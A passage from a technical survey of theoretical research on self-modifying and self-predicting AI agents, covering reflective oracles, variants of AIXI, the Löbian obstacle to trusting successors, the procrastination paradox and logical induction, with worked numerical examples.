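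*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows the same contradiction in the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code and can predict each other perfectly. If the first chooses heads, the second will choose tails. But the first can predict that, so it will choose tails as well, which contradicts the assumption that it chooses heads. The players also can't predict each other by running each other's code, because each simulation would contain another simulation, without end.

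An agent considering a small change to its code also faces this problem. The changed program would be about as powerful as the agent, and it might base its own choices on predictions about what the agent did and why.

### How randomising removes the contradiction

A reflective oracle O answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M prints 1 greater than p?" M can toss coins and can consult O. For a program that always finishes and prints 0 or 1, the oracle must satisfy

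$$\Pr(M=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=1, \qquad \Pr(M=1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p)=0$$

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose D queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 0.5, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no, and then prints the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that D prints 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were 0.8, D would print 1 with probability 0.2, which is below 0.5, so the oracle would have to answer 0 every time and x could not be 0.8. If x were 0.3, D would print 1 with probability 0.7, and the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Only x = 0.5 is consistent. The oracle then answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and D prints each digit half the time.

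Another program can learn D's probability by asking the oracle about other values of p. The oracle will answer 1 for p = 0.49 and 0 for p = 0.51, which reveals the correct odds but not what D will print on any particular run.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once. They also show how an agent can use it to choose an action. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and the agent gives these outcomes utilities of 0.8 and 0.6. It defines a coin that lands on 1 with probability

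$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2} = \frac{0.6-0.8+1}{2} = 0.4$$

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 0.5. The oracle answers 0, which is the better action. If the two actions were equally good, the probability would be 0.5 and the oracle could answer either way, which would do no harm.

The agent never has to run the other programs in its world, so it avoids the endless simulations. Its opponents don't need special treatment, because they are ordinary parts of the program that describes the world. When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. If a game has several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, the oracle determines which one they play.

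### Reflective AIXI

Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, can't be one of its own hypotheses. It needs a halting oracle to avoid getting stuck on programs that run forever, but its hypotheses are programs without one. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) instead give the predictor and its hypotheses the same reflective oracle.

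The predictor is a mixture of programs, one for each hypothesis M, and is itself a program that uses the oracle. Each program in the mixture always finishes. It asks the oracle whether M's probability of printing 1 is above 0.5, then tosses a coin. On heads, it prints the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). On tails, it repeats the process with 0.75 in place of 0.5 if the answer was yes, or 0.25 if it was no, and so on, halving the interval each time. If M's probability is 0.7, the program prints 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/128 + … = 0.7. If M might run forever, the program prints each digit at least as often as M does.

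The predictor's probabilities converge to the correct ones in every environment that a program with the oracle can produce. One such environment always outputs the bit that the predictor considers less likely. The predictor eventually gives each bit a probability of 0.5, which is correct.

Reflective AIXI plans with this predictor in place of the universal prior. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in such a world, it plays an approximate Nash equilibrium.

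This lets reflective AIXI represent any successor program that uses the oracle, whereas standard AIXI can represent only computable ones. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that the agent's hypothesis class includes every modification of its optimal policy that a program with the oracle can compute, so a slightly edited reflective AIXI is a possible successor.

But the agent may still value the rewrite wrongly because, like AIXI, it calculates value as if it will take the best action at every later step. Unless it expects its outputs to stop working, it values the "left" program from the earlier robot example at 1.1 instead of 0.1.

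### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game eventually play almost a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally and assigns some probability to the others' actual strategies. The hard part is finding a set of strategies that contains the best responses to itself.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One small set contains only strategies that cooperate until a chosen step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who believes that its opponent uses one of these strategies does best by using one itself. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers,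 as AIXI is.

Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class that contains every computable policy and also the optimal policies for a Bayesian agent whose prior covers the whole class. This works because the oracle is enough to compute both the agent's predictions and its best action, including when two actions are tied. The agent therefore uses no more computational power than the policies it predicts.

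They also show that a program can approximate one such oracle by searching through partial oracles, which answer only the first k questions and give each answer a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. At level 3, for example, a partial oracle answers three questions, each with a probability of 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. The program can check in finite time whether the answers are consistent with k steps of the machines they describe. It then looks for a more precise version at the next level. The approximations converge to a reflective oracle, although nobody can tell how close the current one is.

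Reflective AIXI is therefore limit computable. Leike and Hutter proved that standard AIXI with an infinite lifetime is not, so the agent that can predict itself is easier to approximate in this respect. This is possible because a reflective oracle gives less information than a halting oracle. If a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the reflective oracle may treat the program's probability of printing 1 as anything from 0.3 to 0.5. Its answers therefore can't be used to determine reliably whether a program halts.

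This freedom creates a problem for an agent that might destroy itself. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next percept can sum to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. The reflective oracle reassigns this probability to ordinary percepts, so the agent loses that estimate. A designer would have to represent destruction explicitly, for example as a state with a reward of 0 forever.

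A Bayesian agent with a bad prior may never try a useful rewrite, even if that prior contains a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that use Thompson sampling, which makes them sometimes act on an unlikely hypothesis. When these agents play any computable game, even one they don't know, the probability that each agent's policy is within a small margin of its best response approaches 1.

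### The 2025 extension

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) give a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which they write that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove. They show that ordinary Bayesian players, without added exploration, come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game if each player's prior gives some weight to every policy in the oracle's class. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about their next reward end up choosing heads about half the time.

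This is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. If one action is better, it should take that action, and if two are equally good, it can take either. With a reflective oracle, the players' beliefs can give two actions exactly the same expected value, and the oracle then breaks the tie at random.

Earlier results by John Nachbar seemed to rule this out. He showed that in games like Matching Pennies, no set of policies can meet four conditions at once:

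- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a policy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- Every player has a nearly optimal response in the set.
- For every random policy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability.

The oracle's class violates the last condition because it contains a policy similar to D. At each step t, this policy queries the oracle for what the program in position t on a list of all programs will do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so at some step it takes an action that the D-like policy would never take.

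All the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify for separate agents, but more reasonable for a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment, and perhaps for the parts of one mind. An agent that builds its own successor could in principle give it the same oracle. Two real programs that only approximate an oracle would not be guaranteed to agree.

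### Self-AIXI

AIXI chooses its next action by searching through all its possible futures, and it repeats the search in every cycle. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero reuse the results of their searches by training a network to predict the moves that the search chooses. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to an agent called Self-AIXI, which replaces the search entirely with predictions of its own behaviour.

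Self-AIXI has two mixtures. One, ξ, is AIXI's usual mixture of environments. The other, ζ, is a mixture of policies, and it predicts what Self-AIXI will do. After every action, the policies that gave that action a high probability gain weight. Self-AIXI then chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where Q is the expected reward of taking action a now and behaving as ζ predicts from then on. The agent picks the best action for the present step only. That action is at least as good as what ζ predicted, so ζ learns to predict slightly better behaviour, and the next choice starts from there.

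This resembles self-improvement, but it is only learning, because Self-AIXI never rewrites its code.

Catt and colleagues proved that, under two conditions, the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI approaches zero as Self-AIXI gains experience. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

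First, Self-AIXI's own policy must be in the mixture, which is another grain of truth problem. Catt and colleagues left open which sets of policies satisfy this requirement. Wyeth and colleagues provide one such set, which consists of the policies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute.

The second condition limits how badly the agent would behave after actions that it doesn't usually take. Suppose a robot can install a planning program that will earn 1 if the robot then runs it and nothing if it doesn't. Keeping the old code earns 0.3. AIXI assumes that it will make the best choice later, so it values installing at 1. Self-AIXI uses its own prediction of what it will do, so if ζ gives only a 20% chance that the robot will run the planner, it values installing at 0.2 and keeps the old code. If the robot had installed the planner, it would have run it, because that would have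 been the best action by then. But it never installs the planner, so it never corrects its prediction.

The condition excludes such cases by comparing how far the agent falls short of the best possible value after different actions. On average, no action may lead to a shortfall more than slightly larger than the one that follows the agent's usual action. If the discount factor is γ, the permitted excess is α and the agent's choices are within β of the best for a single step, its total shortfall is less than

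$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this comes to about 0.18 on a scale where the highest possible value is 1. The formula gives no limit once α reaches about 0.11. Catt and colleagues expect the condition to hold except in exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues call it "slightly unnatural" and point out that nobody has shown that it holds for any particular choice of policies and environments.

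Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI can still predict that a rewrite will make its own later actions worse. Suppose ζ predicts that the robot will choose "right" if it refuses the "left" program, but gives a 90% chance that the robot will choose "left" if it installs the program. Refusing is then worth 1, and installing is worth 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, so the robot refuses. Like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, it judges its predicted future behaviour by its present goal.

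Before its first rewrite, the robot has to predict how it will behave afterwards without ever having seen itself behave that way. The convergence theorem doesn't help, because it assumes that Self-AIXI's formula chooses every action, and after a real rewrite a different program would choose them.

### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. Wyeth and Hutter study a simpler design, joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Each hypothesis must therefore predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

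Actions therefore become evidence about the world. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that its hardware is healthy or damaged, and it can run a repair program. The hypothesis that it is damaged gives a 90% chance that it will run the repair, and the hypothesis that it is healthy gives a 30% chance. If it runs the repair, the probability of damage rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If it doesn't, this probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125. The expected rewards are:

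| | If healthy | If damaged | Value to AIXI | Value to joint AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the repair | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Don't run it | 8 | 2 | 5 | 7.25 |

AIXI runs the repair. Joint AIXI refuses because running it would be evidence that its hardware is damaged, even though refusing has no effect on the hardware. The two agents make the same choice if earlier percepts have revealed whether the robot is damaged. Philosophers call Joint AIXI's way of choosing evidential decision theory. The alternative, causal decision theory, counts only what an action brings about.

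Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a very simple environment, in which each percept is a copy of the agent's last action. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the next percept being a copy doesn't converge to 1. Standard AIXI would learn the pattern, because it takes the actions as given and has to predict only the percepts. Joint AIXI's hypotheses also have to predict the actions, which make up every second step, and they can't do this for the sequences that cause the failure because those sequences are incomputable.

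Normalisation solves this problem for deterministic environments. It divides the universal distribution's probabilities by their sum, so they add up to 1. If the copy has a probability of 0.6 and the other percept has 0.01, normalising raises the copy's probability to 0.6 / 0.61, or about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after normalising, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in any deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken. They doubt that the result extends to environments with chance events, but the question is open.

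The failure may not affect joint AIXI in practice, because the proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI would pick its own actions and might never produce a sequence that causes the failure. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

Predicting its own actions also isn't enough for joint AIXI to evaluate rewrites correctly. It might predict with near certainty that the robot will choose "left" after installing the "left" program. But its value formula still assumes the best action at each later step, even if the program would choose a different one, so it again values installing at 1.1. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that their methods could also analyse a version that looks only one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does.

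### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which describes an environment and the agent inside it, including how the agent learns. The hypothesis class includes every computable universe and, because of the oracles, also universes that contain these agents.

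A hypothesis that describes a universe containing the agent can include a change to the agent's code. Predicting actions and percepts jointly may also make such a hypothesis more probable. Standard AIXI is given its own actions as inputs, so a hypothesis that simulates the agent's computer is no more probable for explaining them. If hypotheses must predict the actions too, one that simulates the computer may need no extra code to do so, whereas one that places the agent outside the world needs a separate description of the agent's policy. The agent's history before its first self-modification could then provide evidence that a program in the computer produces its actions and that replacing the program will change them.

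The same preference for short descriptions leads these agents to expect others to resemble them. If two robots run the same 1,000-bit program, a description of their universe can include the program once and refer to it twice. If they run two unrelated programs of that length, the description needs about 1,000 more bits, so that universe has a far lower prior weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under a universal prior of this kind, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

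In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that gives probability s to the copy making the same choice expects to get 2s from cooperating and s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s, from defecting, so it cooperates if s is above 0.75. Two players that use reflective oracles and reason causally would both defect and get 1 each.

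An agent could also use its own likely choice in a situation as evidence of what a slightly edited successor would do. But the same kind of evidential reasoning led joint AIXI to refuse to repair itself, so a designer can't easily keep the benefit and avoid the risk.

The main theorem about behaviour is that agents converge to approximately a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if their hypotheses include the true universe. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs about the universe, including itself and its similarity to other agents. Those beliefs may still be false about actions the agent never takes, so an agent that wrongly expects a certain self-modification to be fatal could stay in such an equilibrium without ever trying it.

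### Reflective AIXI and recursive self-improvement

Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated way to put AIXI inside its world, but they see one serious limitation. The agent has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version makes a better one. Reflective AIXI can represent a series of successors, but it always finishes its calculations before its next action is due, so it would gain nothing from a successor's greater speed.

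Later work also assumes that agents can consult a reflective oracle without using any time. The policies of Wyeth and colleagues and the universal agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* rely on such oracles.

The approximation of reflective AIXI might be a better way to study this question. Since the agent is limit computable, a program can produce a series of guesses at the agent's next action and output the latest one when time runs out. Faster code would produce more guesses in the same time, so the program would have a reason to improve itself. However, the convergence theorems describe what the guesses converge to, and don't bound the program's error in evaluating a rewrite if it stops early.

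In presenting reflective AIXI, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledged that reflective oracles do not exist in the real world. They expect real systems to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another. The chess program from the earlier example, for instance, would have to assign a probability to each move its improved version might choose. A reflective oracle offers no method for this, because it returns the correct odds without any calculation by the agent.

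## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

Without a reflective oracle, an agent has to judge a successor by reasoning about its program. If the agent acts only on proofs, it can't in general approve a successor that relies on the same proof system, because it can't prove that whatever the system proves is true. This is called the Löbian obstacle. An agent that weighs probabilities can do without such a proof, but it needs some other reason to trust the successor's conclusions and choices before it can work them out itself.

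### Löb's theorem

A proof system T consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. One example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let □φ mean "T proves φ". In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any statement φ and any such system that includes basic arithmetic,

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T already proves φ, even though asserting this conditional for every φ expresses only that T is reliable.

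The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to its own provability: "If T proves this sentence, then φ is true."

1. Suppose T proves ψ. T can then also prove that it proves ψ, because checking a proof is a simple computation. From these two theorems, T can derive φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
3. Suppose T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". It can combine this with step 2 to prove "if T proves ψ, then φ is true".
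4. But that statement is ψ. T therefore proves ψ and, by step 1, also proves φ.

When φ is the false statement "0 = 1", the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ is true" means that T is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, so its design repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest version of such an agent runs into the Löbian obstacle.

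Suppose a parent agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a child that follows the same rule with the same T.

1. The parent can read the child's code, so it can prove that the child will take an action c only if T proves that c is safe.
2. To approve the child, the parent must prove that any action the child takes is safe.
3. It therefore needs to prove, for every c, that if T proves c is safe, then c is safe.
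4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular c only if it proves outright that c is safe. If T proved it for every c, T would also prove that every action is safe, including the most dangerous ones.

The parent therefore can't approve the child by this argument, even though the child is just as careful as the parent. A person who believes that all T's theorems are true could approve the child, but T can't prove that all its theorems are true.

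Because of the Löbian obstacle, an agent can't justify even an ordinary rewrite with the most natural argument, which is that the new program will check its actions as carefully as the old one does. This is more serious than missing a few unusual rewrites whose safety can't be proved.

A parent that could work out everything the child would do and prove each action safe would avoid the obstacle, but it would have little need for the child, just as a chess program that could already search seven moves ahead wouldn't need the rewrite. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", that a theory of trust must allow for successors whose choices the agent can't predict. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares discuss the same problem for agents whose later versions may be far more intelligent than they are.

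Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds a proof in T that the other will. Let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If T proves φ, each program can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and φ is true. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ. The programs cooperate even if their code is different. This works because finding a proof of cooperation causes the programs to cooperate, whereas proving that an action is safe doesn't make it safe.

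### An agent that checks suggestions

Fallenstein and Soares examine the obstacle in a model like Orseau and Ring's, in which an agent's later versions are an ordinary part of its environment. As in Everitt and colleagues' model, each action also determines how the agent chooses its next one.

The agent has a fallback policy, π_fb, which gives a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. It also has a "suggester", a component that may be highly intelligent but that the agent doesn't fully trust. After an observation o, the suggester can propose an action a along with a proof in T that

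$$EU(o,a) \ge EU\bigl(o,\pi_{fb}(o)\bigr)$$

where EU is the expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise it takes the default action. As long as T's theorems are true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. Designers can therefore choose a harmless fallback and rely on the suggester for anything more useful.

Suppose the suggester proposes installing a new agent of the same design, with its own suggester and fallback policy. If π′ is the new agent's policy, the value of this rewrite is

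$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\,EU'_{*} + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\,EU'\bigl(o',\pi'(o')\bigr)$$

P′(o′) is the probability that the new agent receives observation o′. P′(∗) is the probability that the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down, for example because an accident damages the computer. EU′∗ is the expected utility if that happens.

For example, suppose the old fallback is worth 0.6. After the rewrite, there is a 10% chance of a breakdown, worth 0.5. Two other observations are possible, each with a 45% chance, and the new fallback is worth 0.6 after one and 0.7 after the other. If the new agent always followed its fallback, the rewrite would be worth 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.635, more than the old fallback's 0.6.

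The old agent can prove this by arithmetic. It must then prove that the new agent will never do worse than the new fallback. It can show from the code that the new agent departs from the fallback only when it has proved that doing so is no worse. To complete the argument, the old agent must know that the conclusions of such proofs are true, and the Löbian obstacle arises at this step.

Designers might try to fix this by adding an axiom to T that whatever T proves is true. Logicians can construct such an axiom, but by Löb's theorem T would then prove every statement the axiom covers, including that no action is worse than the new fallback's action. T would be inconsistent, so the agent could approve any rewrite, however harmful. If T is ZFC without the extra axiom, the agent can't complete the proof and rejects even obviously safe rewrites.

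### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares use a simpler example to show why too much trust is dangerous. An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code.

The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a good argument that a later version will. Either outcome would achieve the goal, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, relying on the next one's false conclusion that the button will be pressed, so none of them ever presses it.

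This argument applies to any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, regardless of the details of formal logic. An agent that uses ZFC avoids the paradox because it can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it follows its fallback policy and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore warn that a solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox.

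Discounting future rewards would block this particular argument. If pressing the button now is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces the value by 10%, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent has a reason to press it now. But an agent with an inconsistent proof system could still prove that waiting is better.

### Weaker and stronger proof systems

The simplest partial solution, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the axiom that everything T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the latest agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

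A more promising approach has an agent trust its successor only about one kind of statement. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of proof systems, each of which can prove that the next is reliable about statements of the form "for every number n, this check succeeds", where a program can carry out each check. An example is "at every step, the AI has not destroyed the world". If such a statement is false, at least one check will fail. Agents that use these systems can rewrite themselves any number of times without running out of systems.

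Comparisons of expected utility can have this form too. Suppose an agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step t, with a weight γ_t that falls over time. To show that an action a is at least as good as the fallback, it can prove that, for every m and n,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t\,EU(o,a,t) + \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma_t\,EU\bigl(o,\pi_{fb}(o),t\bigr)$$

The left side is the action's expected utility up to step m, plus the highest possible utility at every later step. The right side is the fallback's expected utility up to step n, with nothing added for later steps.

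For example, suppose the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The fallback earns 0.6 a step, or 6 in total, and a proposed rewrite earns 0.5 a step, or 5 in total. When the sums cover only a few steps, the rewrite passes the check because the left side includes a generous estimate of the later steps. When both sums cover 23 steps, the left side is 5.44 and the right side is 5.47, so the rewrite fails. Every rewrite that is worse than the fallback fails for some m and n.

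"Some version of the agent will press the button" is a different kind of statement, because no finite number of steps without a press can disprove it. The agent's limited trust in its successor doesn't cover statements of this kind.

Fallenstein and Soares only outline how their earlier argument would work with these systems. The approach also requires a program that can calculate expected utilities at each step, and no program can do this exactly for AIXI's universal prior. They conclude that finding a fully satisfying solution remains an open problem.

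### Does the obstacle affect the Gödel Machine?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that it does. They model the Gödel Machine as an agent that checks suggestions and, by default, continues as the same machine. The target theorem compares a rewrite with leaving the program unchanged, and they find a problem on each side of that comparison.

A Gödel Machine can't prove that the theorems of a successor Gödel Machine with the same axioms will be true. It could accept only successors with weaker axioms, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

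The machine also has trouble proving an upper bound on the value of leaving its program unchanged. Suppose that leaving it unchanged is actually worth 6, the rewrite is worth 8 and the best possible behaviour is worth 10. The machine can't prove that its axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that its current program will one day derive a contradiction, use it to "prove" that some other rewrite is useful, and by luck choose the best one. This means it can't prove that leaving the program unchanged is worth less than 8.

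Schmidhuber claims that once the machine has proved one target theorem, that theorem covers all later rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares don't dispute this, but they object that the machine may be unable to prove such a theorem. Covering all later rewrites also makes the theorem harder to prove, because the machine has to reason about everything its own proof search might lead it to do.

They show that a natural line of proof fails, not that every target theorem is unprovable. For example, suppose the machine has 100 steps left and can earn at most 1 per step. A new program would press a lever and earn 1 at every step, while the current program will earn nothing in the next step. Switching is worth 100 and not switching is worth at most 99, whatever the current program proves later. The machine can prove this without knowing that its axioms are consistent. It doesn't need to trust the new program's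 reasoning either, because the program only presses a lever.

A successor that keeps searching for proofs is a harder case. Schmidhuber's example of a useful rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The new machine might make the same decisions sooner, but that helps only if the decisions are good.

The Gödel Machine's limited lifetime might avoid the problem. For any fixed length, T can prove that none of its proofs up to that length ends in a contradiction, by checking them all. But that check could take far longer than the proof search it was supposed to support. Löb's theorem also has a version for reasoners with limited memory and speed, so limited resources alone don't remove the problem.

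### Alexander's measure of intelligence

Alexander (2019) found a related limit in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* by ranking agents according to what they know. His agents list only true statements. If an agent knows A and that A implies B, it also knows B. One agent "totally endorses" another if it knows the code that lists the other's knowledge and knows that the other is truthful.

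Alexander measures these agents with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. A program that prints nothing represents 0. If every output of a program represents an ordinal, the program represents the smallest ordinal greater than all of them. For example, a program that prints the program for 0 represents 1, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever represents ω. An agent's intelligence level is the smallest ordinal at least as large as every ordinal for which it knows a program.

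Alexander proves that an agent has a higher level than any agent it totally endorses. Suppose A totally endorses B. A can write a program that runs B's code and prints every program that B knows to represent an ordinal. Because A knows that B is truthful, A knows that all these outputs represent ordinals. A's program therefore represents an ordinal at least as large as B's level. A can then write another program that prints this one and so represents a larger ordinal.

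An agent therefore can't totally endorse a successor that is at least as intelligent as itself. There is also no infinite series of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because a sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever. The weakening proof systems ran out after seven rewrites for a similar reason. Alexander's language lacks the usual symbols for arithmetic, which he takes as a sign that his result doesn't depend on Gödel's kind of self-reference.

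Fallenstein's infinite sequence of proof systems doesn't contradict this result, because each system trusts the next about only one kind of statement, which is much less than total endorsement.

Alexander argues that his result is evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines without end. This is weak evidence, because the result only limits what an agent can know about its successor. An agent might still build a more intelligent successor without knowing that everything the successor concludes will be true. Alexander also describes a master agent that designs better and better agents forever while keeping them all less intelligent than itself.

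The agents in the theorem are also very unlike AIXI or a robot, because they neither act nor observe. Alexander compares them to an intelligent system left in an empty room with nothing to do but list theorems. He compares his measure to an IQ test, which puts people on a single scale even though one person may be more intelligent than another in some ways and less in others.

### Using probabilities instead of proofs

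Ideal AIXI doesn't need proofs, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't affect it. Its difficulties with successors come from its hypotheses and its value function. A computable agent, however, has to judge programs that it can't run to the end. It could use proofs for this, but it could also use test results, past experience or partial calculations.

Such an agent doesn't need to be certain. In the earlier example, it installed the rewrite if the probability of success was above 0.75. If thousands of T's theorems had turned out true, it might assign a probability of 0.99 to the next one and approve a child that relied on T. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But as Demski and colleagues note, he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors.

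An agent that reasons about its successor may also have to reason about its own probabilities, and this can lead to a contradiction. Let G be the statement "the agent gives G a probability below 0.5", and suppose that the agent always knows its exact probabilities. Then no probability it gives G is consistent with what it knows. If it gives G a probability below 0.5, it knows that G is true and should give it a probability of 1. If it gives G a probability of 0.5 or more, it knows that G is false and should give it a probability of 0.

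Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a solution in 2013, which researchers call probabilistic reflection. They require only that, for all fractions a and b,

$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P\bigl(a < P(\varphi) < b\bigr) = 1$$

The agent then knows its own probabilities as precisely as it likes, but not exactly. It can give G a probability of 0.5 and be certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but be unsure whether it is below 0.5. Christiano and colleagues proved that a single assignment of probabilities can meet this condition for every statement at once. A reflective oracle treats program D much as the agent treats G.

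Fallenstein and Soares report that this approach still faces the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Using probabilities therefore doesn't prevent an agent from trusting its successors too much. Demski and colleagues add that computing the system is infeasible.

Experience might help a real agent avoid procrastinating. The agent in the button example faces the same situation at every step, so it can't tell how long it has been waiting. An agent that remembered a thousand delays would have evidence that its later versions would also fail to press the button.

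### Logical induction

Logical induction, introduced by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or disproving them. It could help an agent that has a successor's code but not enough time to work out what the successor will do.

The method builds on a traditional argument about betting. If an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to both a statement and its negation, it should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1, so a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit of $0.20 by selling the agent both. An agent whose probabilities obey the usual laws avoids such losses.

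But if an agent gives each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of 0.1, a bookmaker with a faster computer can calculate the digit and profit from the agent's ignorance. Logical induction therefore requires only that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit the agent without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor, a reasoner that meets this requirement, comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, if P_n is its probability at time n and m is a later time, then

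$$P_n\bigl(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p$$

If the inductor learned only that it would later give a statement a probability above 0.9, it would now give that statement a probability of at least about 0.9. It doesn't need to know the reasoning that would lead to the later probability. This is a probabilistic form of the trust that a proof-based agent can't have in its successor.

The guarantee holds only in the long run, and early beliefs can be almost anything. It also covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, not those of other programs that an agent might install. Even a successor with accurate beliefs might not choose good actions. Joint AIXI, for example, chose not to repair itself because it treated the repair as evidence of damage.

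### When agents want to change how they choose

Under Demski and colleagues' definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify that version. A property tiles if an agent with that property has no motive to remove it from its later versions.

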